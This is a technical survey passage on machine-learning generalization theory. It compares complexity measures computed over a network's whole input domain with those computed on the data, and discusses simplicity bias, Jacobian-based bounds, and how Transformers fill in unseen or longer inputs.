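Grids quickly become too large to evaluate as the number of inputs grows. With ten values per input, two inputs need 100 points, but the 784 pixels of an MNIST image need 10⁷⁸⁴. At the resolution that Teney and colleagues used, two inputs need 4,096 points and 784 inputs need about 10¹⁴¹⁶. They therefore calculated the frequency and polynomial scores only for networks with two inputs. Complete tables of binary functions have nearly the same problem, since a function of 30 inputs needs about a billion entries.

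Random points are enough to estimate an average over the whole input domain, so no grid is needed. If a quantity always lies between 0 and 1, 10,000 random points usually give its mean to within 0.01, whether there are two inputs or 784. But if the inputs are images and each pixel's brightness is chosen uniformly at random, the images are grey static, and the sample accurately measures only how a network responds to static. Nearly all such images have an average brightness between 47% and 53%, while MNIST digits, which are mostly black, average about 13%.

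For images, Teney and colleagues replaced the grid with straight lines between random corners of the cube [−1, 1]^d. Every pixel at a corner is either fully black or fully white, so these lines also pass through images that look like static. Still, the compression score along them was related to what networks learned from real digits. Each training image showed a digit beside a strip whose brightness also indicated the answer. A multiplier in front of each activation function controlled the complexity of the untrained network. With hyperbolic tangents, Gaussian curves and sine waves, networks of low complexity relied on the strip, and those of intermediate complexity recognised the digits best. At higher complexity, recognition got worse.

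This is probably the best evidence that complexity far from the data can be informative about behavior on the data. But the multiplier presumably makes the function more complex on both digits and static, so the experiment can't show which region's complexity matters. Testing that would require networks that are simple in one region and complex in the other.

Part of the contrast between ReLUs and sine waves also depends on the choice of box. A neuron that computes sin(wx) goes through ten times as many cycles on [−10, 10] as on [−1, 1], the same effect as multiplying w by ten. On a small enough box, its output is almost linear. A ReLU network without thresholds satisfies f(cx) = c·f(x) for every positive c, so it has the same shape on a box of any size. Teney and colleagues chose [−1, 1] because people commonly scale their data to that range, so the data had some influence on the measure.

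Even a measure that covers every input can depend on how the inputs are encoded. If we encode the perceptron's seven binary inputs as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, every input x has an opposite, −x, for which the perceptron gives the opposite output. The perceptron then outputs 1 for exactly 64 of the 128 inputs, whatever its weights, and the preference for low entropy disappears. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* treats this as an exception due to symmetry, and adding layers or random thresholds restores the preference.

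### Functions defined on a test set

Studies usually deal with the size of the domain by considering only a small part of it. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) defines a function by the labels a network gives to the images in a finite training set and test set. The paper considers only networks that fit the training set, so two functions differ only if their test labels do. With two classes and 100 test images, for example, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ functions, or about 10³⁰.

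Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million copies of each network and counted how often each list of test labels appeared. These frequencies were close to the probabilities P(f | S) from random weights, which they estimated by treating the network as infinitely wide. The match held for several network designs and training methods, on images, film reviews and radar data. They conclude that networks generalize mainly because of the bias in random weights, and that stochastic gradient descent makes a smaller difference.

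Restricting functions to a test set coarse-grains the functions on the full input space, so the probabilities apply to lists of labels rather than to whole functions. The probability of a list is the sum of the probabilities of all the functions that produce it, including any that are wildly irregular outside the test set. A finding that simple labellings are common therefore concerns complexity on the data.

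Valle Pérez and colleagues also restricted the inputs when they moved from seven-bit strings to photographs, using 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images. Photographs have no natural order, so the compressed length of a list of their labels would depend on the order chosen. They instead used the critical sample ratio, which is the share of images that have another input within a fixed distance to which the network gives a different label. Labellings with a low ratio were more probable, but the ratio again measures complexity only at the data and in small neighbourhoods around them.

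Their guarantee of generalization doesn't involve the rest of the domain either. For a training set of m examples and the idealised procedure of drawing weights at random, the expected error ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. P(S) depends only on how random networks label the training inputs. If they labelled 10,000 images by coin tosses, P(S) would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, and the bound would be no better than 50%. For a convolutional network that sorted MNIST digits into two groups, the bound was 13.4%, which corresponds to a P(S) of roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰. The actual error was 2.3%.

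A preference can exist before anyone has seen the labels and still be measured at the inputs that occur in the data. The argument for whole-domain measures does not account for this. The theorem that extra ReLU layers strengthen the preference for low entropy holds for any finite set of inputs, so it is independent of the data without requiring an average over the whole domain.

### The volume hypothesis

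According to the volume hypothesis, most weight settings that fit a training set also generalize well, so training doesn't need a special tendency to find them. Earlier tests of the hypothesis gave conflicting results. Drawing weights at random did worse than stochastic gradient descent on training sets of up to 32 examples, but a study using methods from molecular dynamics supported the hypothesis on larger sets.

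Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, examined the range in between. They used networks whose weights are all 1 or −1, so volume is the number of weight settings. Their smallest network has 75,958 weights, far too many to try every setting, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. How strongly the walk must avoid each combination in order to visit them all equally often shows how many settings produce that combination.

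The table shows results for this network on MNIST. The second column gives the most common test accuracy among settings that fit every training image.

| Training images | Random weights that fit | Gradient descent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The advantage of gradient descent usually shrank as the training set grew, but for a deeper network on MNIST it increased from 8.3 points with 300 images to 12.6 with 600. Random weights thus account for much of the accuracy on larger training sets, but gradient descent still added several points in every case. It is uncertain whether the trend continues for networks with continuous weights and much more data.

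Pakman and colleagues argue that volume can't be the fundamental explanation, because how well a network generalizes depends on the distribution of test inputs. They consider simplicity bias better defined, since it describes how likely random weights are to produce each function. But those probabilities also depend on which inputs are considered. For example, two networks that agree on all 10,000 test digits but disagree on static are the same function when inputs are limited to the test set, but not over the whole domain.

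The choice of inputs matters for their account of why drawing random weights until they fit the training examples generalizes. If each draw has a probability p of producing the target function, the expected number of draws is at most 1/p, so the procedure is roughly like choosing from a list of 1/p functions. A simple target has a large p, so the list is short and a few examples are enough to single out a good function. On a finite set of digits, the target is the list of correct labels. Over the whole domain, it would also have to include a correct label for every image of static, which isn't defined by the task of recognising digits.

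## Which inputs predict accuracy on new data from the same distribution

A network's test error is the probability that it misclassifies an input drawn from the data distribution. If two networks disagree only on inputs with total probability p, their test errors differ by at most p. Making a network extremely jagged on images of static could therefore greatly increase its whole-domain complexity without changing its test error. This is the main argument for measuring complexity on the data.

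The claim about test error is correct, but complexity away from the data could still help predict accuracy, because a network's design may shape the function both near the data and away from it. Teney and colleagues found that complexity along lines through random noise was related to what networks learned from images of digits.

Taken strictly, the argument also counts against the full Jacobian norm at data points, because that norm includes slopes in directions along which the data never vary.

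Low complexity on the data doesn't guarantee low test error. A network that gives every CIFAR-10 photograph the same label has zero slope everywhere and gets 90% of them wrong. We can expect complexity to predict test error only among networks that fit their training examples about equally well.

### Networks that fit every training image

Novak and colleagues studied 2,160 fully connected networks that all classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. The networks came from a sweep over many widths, depths of up to 65 layers, five activation functions and five optimizers (rules for updating the weights). For each network, they compared the average Jacobian norm at the test images with the generalization gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. Networks with a larger norm tended to have a larger gap, and the same was true on three other image collections.

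The number of transitions between linear regions, counted along paths close to the test images, did not correlate with the generalization gap. This number depends heavily on how many neurons a network has, and large networks often generalized well. The network with the smallest gap had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest network that could fit the training images.

Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in one respect. Random labels, training without data augmentation, and hard sigmoid activation functions (which level off for large inputs) instead of ReLUs generally widened the gap and raised both the Jacobian norm and the number of transitions. Using all 50,000 images at each training step, instead of small batches, also widened the gap and raised the Jacobian norm, but not the number of transitions. This last comparison doesn't isolate batch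 size, because full-batch training also used a different optimizer.

These results show that the slope at test inputs is informative, but not whether it is more informative than the slope elsewhere, because Novak and colleagues did not also score the 2,160 networks at random inputs.

### Slope or confidence

Novak and colleagues differentiated the predicted probabilities, as in the ellipse experiments, so the Jacobian norm also depends on how confident a network is. If the raw scores are equally steep, the norm at an image is almost as small for a network that is confidently wrong about it as for one that is confidently right.

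Novak and colleagues found this pattern at individual test images. Those with the largest Jacobian norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. The average norm therefore partly measures how often the network is undecided. A network that is undecided about many test images will probably get some of them wrong, whatever the shape of its raw scores, so the norm's correlation with the gap may reflect the network's confidence as much as its geometry.

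Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran, in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, tested similar measures on two families of convolutional networks, VGG and ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the Jacobian norm and the variance of the change in output when random noise is added to the inputs. The table gives the correlation of each measure with test loss.

| Measure | From probabilities | From raw scores |
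|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm | 0.116 | 0.414 |
| Response to random noise | 0.381 | 0.648 |

The Jacobian norm of the probabilities did worst here, although it did well in the earlier study by Novak and colleagues, who found the raw scores less predictive. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the earlier study predicted accuracy and this one predicted test loss. Dividing all of a classifier's raw scores by 10 doesn't change its accuracy, but it divides the noise measure by 100 and, for a very overconfident classifier, the test loss by about 10. A measure based on raw scores can therefore predict test loss partly because it depends on the scale of the scores, which doesn't help predict accuracy.

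The same problem affects a wider comparison by Forouzesh and colleagues, who report a correlation of 0.97 between the logarithms of sensitivity and test loss. Some of the networks they compare started with very large weights, and their losses vary over many orders of magnitude. A network that gives all ten categories equal probability has a loss of only 2.3, so most of that range must come from confident mistakes.

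Batch normalization lowered both the sensitivity to noise and the test loss in their experiments. Humayun and colleagues had found that it produces more boundaries between linear regions near the data. A network can evidently have many boundaries near its data and still respond weakly to noise there, which is another reason to distrust boundary counts as predictors of accuracy.

Low sensitivity isn't desirable for every purpose. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) examines image encoders, networks that turn pictures into lists of numbers for other systems to use. It hypothesizes that an encoder must respond to many independent directions of change to represent combinations of features. It therefore uses the Jacobian to measure how evenly an encoder's sensitivity is spread over directions, and relates this to compositional ability instead of test error.

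### Measures computed from the weights

Some measures use no inputs, and they offer a partial comparison with whole-domain complexity. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examine several of these, including the path norm, which combines the products of weights along all paths through a network. They trained ResNet-50s on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. With small training sets, the path norm was around 100,000 under one common optimizer and around 0.1 under another, though test error was nearly the same. The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted every training example.

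A bound based on P(S), the probability that random weights fit the training set, did much better. The bound rose steadily with the share of wrong labels and ranked MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the right order of difficulty. It uses only the function's values at the training inputs, so the result is some evidence for measuring complexity on the data. But the path norm may have failed because it depends on how the weights represent the function, not because it covers the whole domain. The bound also doesn't depend on how a network was trained, so it can't explain why one training method generalizes better than another.

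### From slope to variance

Geometric complexity, the mean squared slope of the raw scores, is the on-data measure with the most developed theory. Dherin and colleagues found that many training choices known to improve accuracy, including weight decay, large learning rates and small batches, also lower geometric complexity. As they widened a ResNet18, its geometric complexity and test loss both fell, rose and fell again, a pattern called double descent.

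*Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) presents the average squared slope at the training points as an estimate of the integral of the squared slope over the entire input space. That integral is intractable for a deep network. But the average and the integral can differ greatly unless the data are spread evenly over the space.

Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2023), in *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity*, try to turn the average into a guarantee. They start from the Poincaré inequality,

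Var_μ(f) ≤ ρ · E_μ[‖∇f‖²],

where μ is the distribution of the inputs and ρ is a constant that depends only on μ. If a function is nearly flat on the data, its values there must therefore be close to their mean. For a standard normal distribution ρ is 1, and the function f(x) = x has a variance of 1 and a mean squared slope of 1, so it reaches the limit exactly.

For two classes, their theorem states that the test error is at most

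R + 12√π · (a₂ + √(a₁ρ/δ)) / (γm) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Here m is the number of training examples, a₁ is a limit on the mean squared slope over the distribution, and a₂ is a limit on the size of the mean output. R is the average penalty for training examples that the network gets wrong or gets right by a margin of less than γ. The proof uses the Poincaré inequality to confine most outputs to a limited range, then argues that a class of functions with such outputs is too small to fit arbitrary labels.

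### Spikes

That conclusion is wrong when there are two or more inputs. *Asymptotic behavior of $\ell_p$-based Laplacian regularization in semi-supervised learning* (El Alaoui, Cheng and colleagues, 2016) explains why for methods that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In d dimensions, a spike of height 1 and radius r has a slope of 1/r and occupies a volume proportional to r^d, so it adds an amount proportional to r^(d−2) to the mean squared slope. If d is at least 3, this amount approaches zero as the spike narrows. If d is 2, the same is true for a spike with a slightly different shape.

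Suppose 10,000 training inputs are spread uniformly over a cube with sides of length 1, and their labels are coin tosses. A function can be zero except for a spike of radius one millionth at each training input, pointing up or down according to the label. This function fits every label with a margin of 1, and its mean squared slope is about 0.04. With δ = 0.05, the formula of Munn and colleagues bounds its error at about 4%, but no function can predict coin tosses with an error below 50%.

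The theorem therefore can't hold as stated. The proof counts how many distinguishable values a single output can take, but it should count the possible lists of m outputs, which can vary separately.

With one input, a spike of radius r adds an amount proportional to 1/r to the measure, so narrow spikes are penalised heavily. With more inputs, averaging a higher power of the slope can also penalise spikes, but El Alaoui and colleagues show that the power must exceed the number of dimensions, so data that vary in ten dimensions need a power above ten. As the power grows, the average depends less on how often each input occurs, and in the limit it becomes the steepest slope anywhere. A measure that reliably detects spikes is therefore less sensitive to the data distribution than one that is liable to miss them.

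A small Jacobian norm at test points doesn't rule out memorisation either, because a function can memorise training points with narrow spikes that test inputs would almost never land on. The correlation Novak and colleagues found must depend on the kinds of functions training produces, which seldom consist of isolated spikes. For the same reason, the bound for deep and shallow data covers only solutions where gradient descent can settle.

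Munn and colleagues also tracked a ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with correct and with random labels. Geometric complexity and the generalization gap rose together in every case. This evidence doesn't depend on the theorem, but it is fairly weak, because any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated.

### Separate clusters

Munn and colleagues point out that the Poincaré inequality fails for some distributions. Suppose half the data lie between −2 and −1 and half between 1 and 2, and a function is −1 on the first cluster and +1 on the second. The function changes only in the gap between the clusters, where there are no data, so its slope on the data is 0. Its variance is 1, so no finite ρ satisfies the inequality.

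Munn and colleagues consider this case pathological, because one image can usually be morphed smoothly into another, which would make the support connected. But a connected support does not guarantee a useful bound. If a fraction p of the data is spread evenly over the gap and the function rises linearly across it, the mean squared slope is p and the variance is still close to 1. The constant ρ must then be at least about 1/p, or a million if one input in a million falls in the gap.

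If the two clusters are two classes, a perfect classifier should have zero slope on the data. *Overcoming the curse of dimensionality with Laplacian regularization in semi-supervised learning* (2020) similarly assumes that the true function varies smoothly where data are dense and may change sharply where they are sparse. It argues that, under this assumption, a few labels are enough if there are plenty of unlabelled data.

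El Alaoui and colleagues analyze an example where the true function is −1 on the left and +1 on the right, with a steep rise of width 2ε between them, where data are rare. They compare a method that limits the average squared slope, with more weight where data are dense, to one that limits the steepest slope. Their bound on the first method's error doesn't depend on ε, while the bound for the second grows as ε^(−2/3), so it is 100 times as large when ε is 0.001 as when ε is 1. These are only upper bounds, but in simulations the second method also got worse as the rise became steeper, while the first did not.

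On-data slope can fail to predict accuracy on new data when there are many clusters and the training set misses some of them. Imagine 1,000 equally common clusters in a row, with the label −1 for the first 500 and +1 for the rest. A training set of 1,000 random examples will miss about 368 clusters. One function that fits the examples changes sign once, near the middle, and gets nearly every input right. Another fits them too but is wrong on every missed cluster, or about 37% of inputs. Both functions can be flat on every cluster, which gives them zero slope on the data, but the second changes sign hundreds of times between clusters.

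Slopes in the gaps between clusters can help predict error on new data from the same distribution, because a continuous function that gives different answers on two clusters must change somewhere between them. The function's values in the gaps still don't affect the test error, since no data fall there.

### Distance to the decision boundary

One measure that takes gaps into account is the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the network puts in a different class. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) calls this class stability. Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the slope of the raw scores but not the class stability.

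They prove a bound on the generalization gap for a finite set F of classifiers whose average distance is at least S. The main term is proportional to

(√c / S) · √(ln|F| / nd),

where n is the number of training examples, d is the number of input dimensions and |F| is the number of classifiers in the set. For a network with rounded weights, ln|F| is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Doubling the average distance therefore reduces this term as much as collecting four times as many examples. The constant c comes from an assumption called isoperimetry, which requires every function of limited steepness to be nearly constant over most of the data. Widely separated clusters strain this assumption as they do the Poincaré inequality, although von Berg and colleagues note that their results extend to mixtures of distributions that satisfy it.

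The bound also implies that, if the labels are noisy, a network that fits them all can keep a large average distance only if it has on the order of nd parameters. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, nd is about 154 million, though it would be much smaller if d were the dimension of the data manifold.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average distance to the decision boundary increased with network width and tracked test accuracy, while measures based on weight size were largely uninformative. Von Berg and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of more than forty measures, in which this distance was one of the few that consistently correlated with generalization. The distance is an imperfect guide because the nearest boundary may lie just off the data manifold, where it has no effect on ordinary test error. Adversarial examples show that this happens in networks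 with excellent test accuracy.

### Regions that contain data

*Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound from a different Jacobian, the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. For each training input, these derivatives form a vector gᵢ with one entry per parameter. If the vectors for many inputs point in nearly the same few directions, changing the parameters can alter the network's predictions in only a few effective ways, however many parameters it has.

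The number of such directions is the effective dimension. In the simplest case it is

Σⱼ (μⱼ / (μⱼ + λ))²,

where μⱼ is the strength of the derivatives in direction j and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. With λ = 0.01, a direction of strength 1 counts as 0.98 and one of strength 0.001 as only 0.008. Deeper networks and other nonlinear models need a correction for the curvature of the loss.

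If the training error is close to zero and the noise in the labels has variance 1, the expected generalization gap is at most about 2/n times the effective dimension. With an effective dimension of 50 and 10,000 examples, that limit is 0.01. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Kharel and colleagues bound the effective dimension using only the number of linear regions that contain training data and the steepness of the derivatives within them. In one experiment, a network had 51,712 parameters but orders of magnitude fewer occupied regions. The bound on the gap stayed above the observed gaps but close to them in all the settings they plotted, with both artificial and real data.

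This connects regions to generalization more strongly than the transition counts did, but for a narrower kind of generalization. The theory assumes squared loss and a penalty on large weights, and its test examples have the same inputs as the training examples, differing only in label noise. The bound therefore limits how much noise the network has memorised, but doesn't cover what the network predicts between its training inputs.

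## How networks fill in inputs they never saw

A network's test error gives no information about its outputs outside the support of the data distribution. Measures of complexity over the whole input domain may help predict those outputs. The argument for using them starts from what training leaves undetermined.

### Why values on seen inputs aren't enough

Even with unlimited examples, training determines the function only on inputs that can occur in training. A measure that uses only the function's values at those inputs gives the same score to every interpolator, meaning every function that fits the training data exactly. Yet networks retrained from new random weights often extend the function to other inputs in nearly the same way, so the choice among interpolators isn't random. Whatever determines that choice must depend on more than the values at training inputs, and to describe it as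 a property of the learned function, we have to include other inputs.

This argument is a reason to measure complexity on more inputs than the data contains, but not necessarily over the whole input domain. For example, sensitivity at seen inputs distinguishes x₂ from x₁x₂, and the only unseen inputs needed to compute it are one flip away from seen ones.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, make the same argument about language models. They trained a small Transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a follows a b. A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero in training, and the loss doesn't depend on how the model completes it. The model could still make the counts match, and did for 43.7% of such prompts, averaged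 over 20 training runs, while untrained models never did. Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more models with an extra loss term that rewarded either good or bad completions of these prompts. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but they differed widely in how often they matched the counts on these prompts.

The conclusion that we need a score over a larger domain is less secure than the premises. The network's design, initial weights and training procedure may determine the chosen continuation, which may not minimize any simple score of functions. In *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) prove that even for a single ReLU neuron, no explicit function of the parameters exactly describes which solution training selects, although an approximate description exists. This also rules out an exact, explicit score of the learned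 function, because the parameters determine that function and any such score is therefore a function of the parameters. Simplicity scores can also mispredict which functions networks favour. Mingard and colleagues found that their networks had no bias towards a function whose table of outputs just repeats 1001, although that table compresses well.

For some networks, though, a suitable score exists. *How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function* (2023) studies wide ReLU networks that keep a random first layer and train only the last one. For these networks, gradient descent without an explicit penalty has the same effect as minimizing the loss plus a penalty on how irregular the function is.

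### The interpolator of lowest degree

Abbe and colleagues propose a description for functions whose inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. In their setting, called generalization on the unseen, the network trains on every input outside the unseen domain until its error on those inputs is practically zero. They then measure its average loss over the unseen domain. Because the network already fits all the other inputs, this loss depends only on which interpolator it learned.

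One hypothesis is that networks learn the minimum-degree interpolator, the function that fits the training data with the smallest degree profile, comparing the longest products first. Suppose the target is x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄ and x₁ is always +1 in training. The minimum-degree interpolator is then x₂ + x₃x₄, which replaces each product with a shorter one that has the same value on the training inputs. The minimum-degree interpolator is unique, because if two different functions shared the smallest profile, their average would also fit the data and have a smaller profile.

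Abbe and colleagues can prove this for random features models, which have one hidden layer with fixed random weights and train only the output weights. Gradient descent from zero reaches the interpolator g that needs the smallest output weights. As the number of neurons grows, the sum of their squares becomes proportional to

Σ_T ĝ(T)² / φ_{|T|},

where ĝ(T) is the coefficient of the product of the entries in T, and φₖ measures how strongly the random neurons express products of k entries. With d inputs and a suitable activation function, φₖ is of the order of d⁻ᵏ. A product of k entries therefore costs about dᵏ, and each additional factor makes it about d times as expensive.

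This answers the objection for one kind of model. The rule "use the smallest output weights" is about parameters, but it translates into a score of functions over the whole domain. The model's bias still depends on the activation function. With ReLUs, a random features model has no bias toward products of three entries over products of four.

For other models, the evidence varies.

| Model | Evidence | Result |
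|---|---|---|
| Random features | Proof for targets that depend on few of many inputs, with suitable activation functions | Minimum degree |
| Linear networks with a separate chain of weights for each input | Proof for linear targets with one input fixed and small initial weights | The fixed input has almost no effect |
| Fully connected linear networks with two layers | Proof under similar conditions, with a further condition on the initial weights | The fixed input has almost no effect |
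| Transformer with attention in both directions | Experiments | Very close to minimum degree |
| ReLU network with four hidden layers | Experiments | A mixture of the minimum-degree function and the target |

The main Transformer experiments used three target functions of 15 inputs, with ten training runs each. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac (2026) says the evidence for the hypothesis is limited to experiments and much simpler architectures. Lintilhac proves that Transformers can generalize well on low-degree targets, but the proof assumes an idealized training procedure.

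### Three voters

Suppose a network has to learn the majority vote of three voters, and voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training. It sees six of the eight possible combinations. Majority has degree 3, but

g = ½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)

agrees with it on all six and has degree 2. This is the minimum-degree interpolator. The two functions differ on both unseen combinations.

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | Majority | g |
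|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1, −1, −1 | −1 | −3 |

Unlike majority, g doesn't treat all voters alike. If a positive output means that +1 wins, then +1 wins when voters 1 and 2 both vote for it, but voter 3 decides the outcome when they both vote −1.

Abbe and colleagues tested this with 32,768 training examples and 40 inputs, of which three were voters and the other 37 were irrelevant. The random features model learned g, and the Transformer came close to it. The ReLU network with four hidden layers learned a function between g and majority. None of the models recovered majority, although it is the more symmetric function.

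The number of irrelevant inputs affects how complex each function is for a random features model. If all the constants of proportionality were 1, majority would have complexity ¾d + ¼d³ and g would have complexity 1.5d + ½d², where d is the total number of inputs. Both equal 9 with three inputs, but with 40, majority's complexity is about 16,000 and g's is 860. Irrelevant inputs also changed what a Transformer learned in an experiment by Abbe and colleagues. The target was the product of four inputs, one of which was fixed in training. The Transformer nearly recovered the target when there were no other inputs, but switched to the product of the three that varied as irrelevant inputs were added.

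Total influence, another whole-domain measure, ranks majority and g in the opposite order. It is the sum of the squared coefficients, each multiplied by the length of its product. For majority it is 1.5, the same as its average sensitivity. For g, grouping products by length gives 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5. A network that minimized total influence would therefore learn majority rather than g. This reversal depends on scale, because g has larger outputs, including the −3. Dividing each total by the function's mean squared output leaves majority at 1.5 and lowers g to 1.25. The argument for looking beyond the data therefore doesn't determine which measure to use or how to normalize it.

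### When networks choose something else

Small changes to a Transformer can change how it fills in unseen inputs. Abbe and colleagues removed the position embeddings, which tell the network where each entry stands, and let each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The target was x₀x₁, the product of the first two of 16 entries. With x₁ fixed at +1, the network learned almost exactly x₀, as the hypothesis predicts. Fixing x₀ instead gives the same task with the inputs in a different order, but the network then learned about 0.45x₁ + 0.55x₀x₁.

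Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, changed how a Transformer fills in unseen inputs. They added an adjustable mask to the attention scores and initialized it to favour interactions that the task requires. In one task, the network had to learn the product of two entries without seeing the case in which both are −1. The minimum-degree interpolator is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which gives −3 in the unseen case instead of +1. An ordinary Transformer was right on 100% of seen inputs and 0% of unseen ones, as this interpolator would be. With the mask, the Transformer was right on 100% of both.

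The mask raised accuracy on unseen inputs from 60% to 100% for the majority vote of three, again with perfect accuracy on seen inputs. In the voter example above, g would be right on half the unseen inputs. When Ma and colleagues built the same pattern into the initial attention weights instead of a mask, unseen accuracy on the product of two stayed at 0%, apparently because training erased the pattern. The mask isn't a general remedy, because it requires knowing in advance which inputs interact. But it shows that a network's design can determine what the network computes on unseen inputs without affecting its performance on seen ones.

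The way we encode the inputs matters too. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, trained a Transformer on the product x₁x₂ with 15 entries that could each be −1, 0 or 1. In training, at least one of x₁ and x₂ was always 1. The minimum-degree interpolator is again x₁ + x₂ − 1, but the Transformer settled very close to

½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²),

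which has degree 4. The table compares the three functions on the unseen values of x₁ and x₂.

| x₁, x₂ | Product | Minimum degree | Learned polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0, −1 or −1, 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

On all nine combinations of x₁ and x₂, seen and unseen, the learned polynomial equals the smaller of the two entries. This function has a high degree but a short description ("take the smaller number"), so the result counts against degree as the measure of simplicity, but not necessarily against a preference for simple functions. The outcome also depended on the learning rate. At a tenth of the rate, the coefficients had not settled after six million steps, though the network still seemed to be converging to a function of at least degree 2. In another experiment, where the target was the constant 1 and x₁ was always 1, the Transformer did learn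 the minimum-degree function, which does not depend on x₁.

Random features models can fail even on that constant target. Pushkin and colleagues prove that a model with the activation function (1 + z)² and many inputs that each take at least three values learns ⅖x₁ + ⅗ instead of 1. Degrees are easy to compare when inputs are +1 or −1 because the penalty on a function splits into a separate term for each product of inputs, but with integer inputs the terms interact.

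The minimum-degree rule holds again if the values are encoded as roots of unity, which are equally spaced points on a circle in the complex plane. With two values, these points are +1 and −1, so the original setting was a special case. The rule also holds for integers if the random weights are small enough. An explanation based on degree therefore has to include the encoding and the scale of the weights as well as the sampling region.

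### Longer inputs

Length generalization is success on inputs longer than any in training. Abbe and colleagues study a version that fixes the number of entries and defines "length" as the number of −1s. The target is parity, the product of all the entries, and training includes only inputs with at most r −1s. With three entries and r = 1, the minimum-degree interpolator is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2. It matches parity on the four training inputs, but gives −3 instead of +1 when there are two −1s, and −5 instead of −1 when there are three.

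For the parity of k entries, the mean squared error of this interpolator over all inputs is provably greater than the square of the binomial coefficient C(k − 1, r). With 15 entries and r = 10, training covers 94% of all possible inputs, yet the mean squared error is over a million. Real networks may not follow the interpolator exactly. In an experiment with 15 entries, a ReLU network gave less weight to the full product and more weight to shorter products as r decreased, as the theory predicts.

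The same theorem gives a condition for success. Inputs with at most r coordinates equal to −1 determine every function of degree at most r, so if the target is one of these functions, the minimum-degree interpolator is right everywhere. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) uses a more general version of this idea, called length complexity. It is the shortest length N such that any two different rules with descriptions no longer than c give different answers on some string of length at most N. If training includes every string up to length N and the true rule has a description no longer than c, the simplest rule that fits must be the true one.

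*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) proves that choosing the simplest fitting rule works whenever any learning method can give a guarantee of this kind. Finding that rule is computationally intractable in general. These results assume that training includes every short input, whereas *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) gives bounds that depend on both the number and the length of the training examples. Sampling from a limited region can therefore be enough when complexity is limited over all lengths, provided that the learner looks for the simplest rule.

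Pushkin and colleagues' results make it risky to extend the explanation of parity to arithmetic, because digits take ten values, and a Transformer may then fill in unseen inputs with a function that doesn't have the lowest degree. Program length is another candidate measure of complexity. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses RASP-L, a small programming language designed to contain only operations that Transformers can easily learn. Networks trained on tasks with short RASP-L programs, such as sorting and finding the most common symbol, generalized well to longer inputs. Networks trained on parity or ordinary addition did no better than chance on examples five or more tokens longer than those in training. Writing sums with their digits in reverse order and marking each digit's position shortens the program for addition. Most networks trained in this format on sums of more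 than 40 digits could add numbers of 50 digits.

The lowest-degree function that fits the data may not be the one with the shortest program. In one experiment with the logical AND of all the inputs, a Transformer learned something other than the minimum-degree interpolator, possibly the function with the shortest program. Abbe and colleagues regard this as a boundary case because there were no irrelevant inputs. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) expresses doubt that a short program makes a task easy to learn, since a large Transformer with random weights probably starts out mixing many computations together. Parity may also be hard to learn because random weights favour functions of low sensitivity. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) argues that this bias strongly limits what trained Transformers can generalize to.

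In *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that no learning method generalizes to longer inputs for every possible target, so the design has to include some assumption about the task. They illustrate this with a simplified attention model whose weights depend only on positions. With absolute position encodings, training on short inputs gives the model no useful weights for later positions. Relative encodings use the same weight for every pair of positions at a given distance, so the model can learn that weight from short inputs and generalize to longer ones, as long as the target doesn't need distances that never occur in training.

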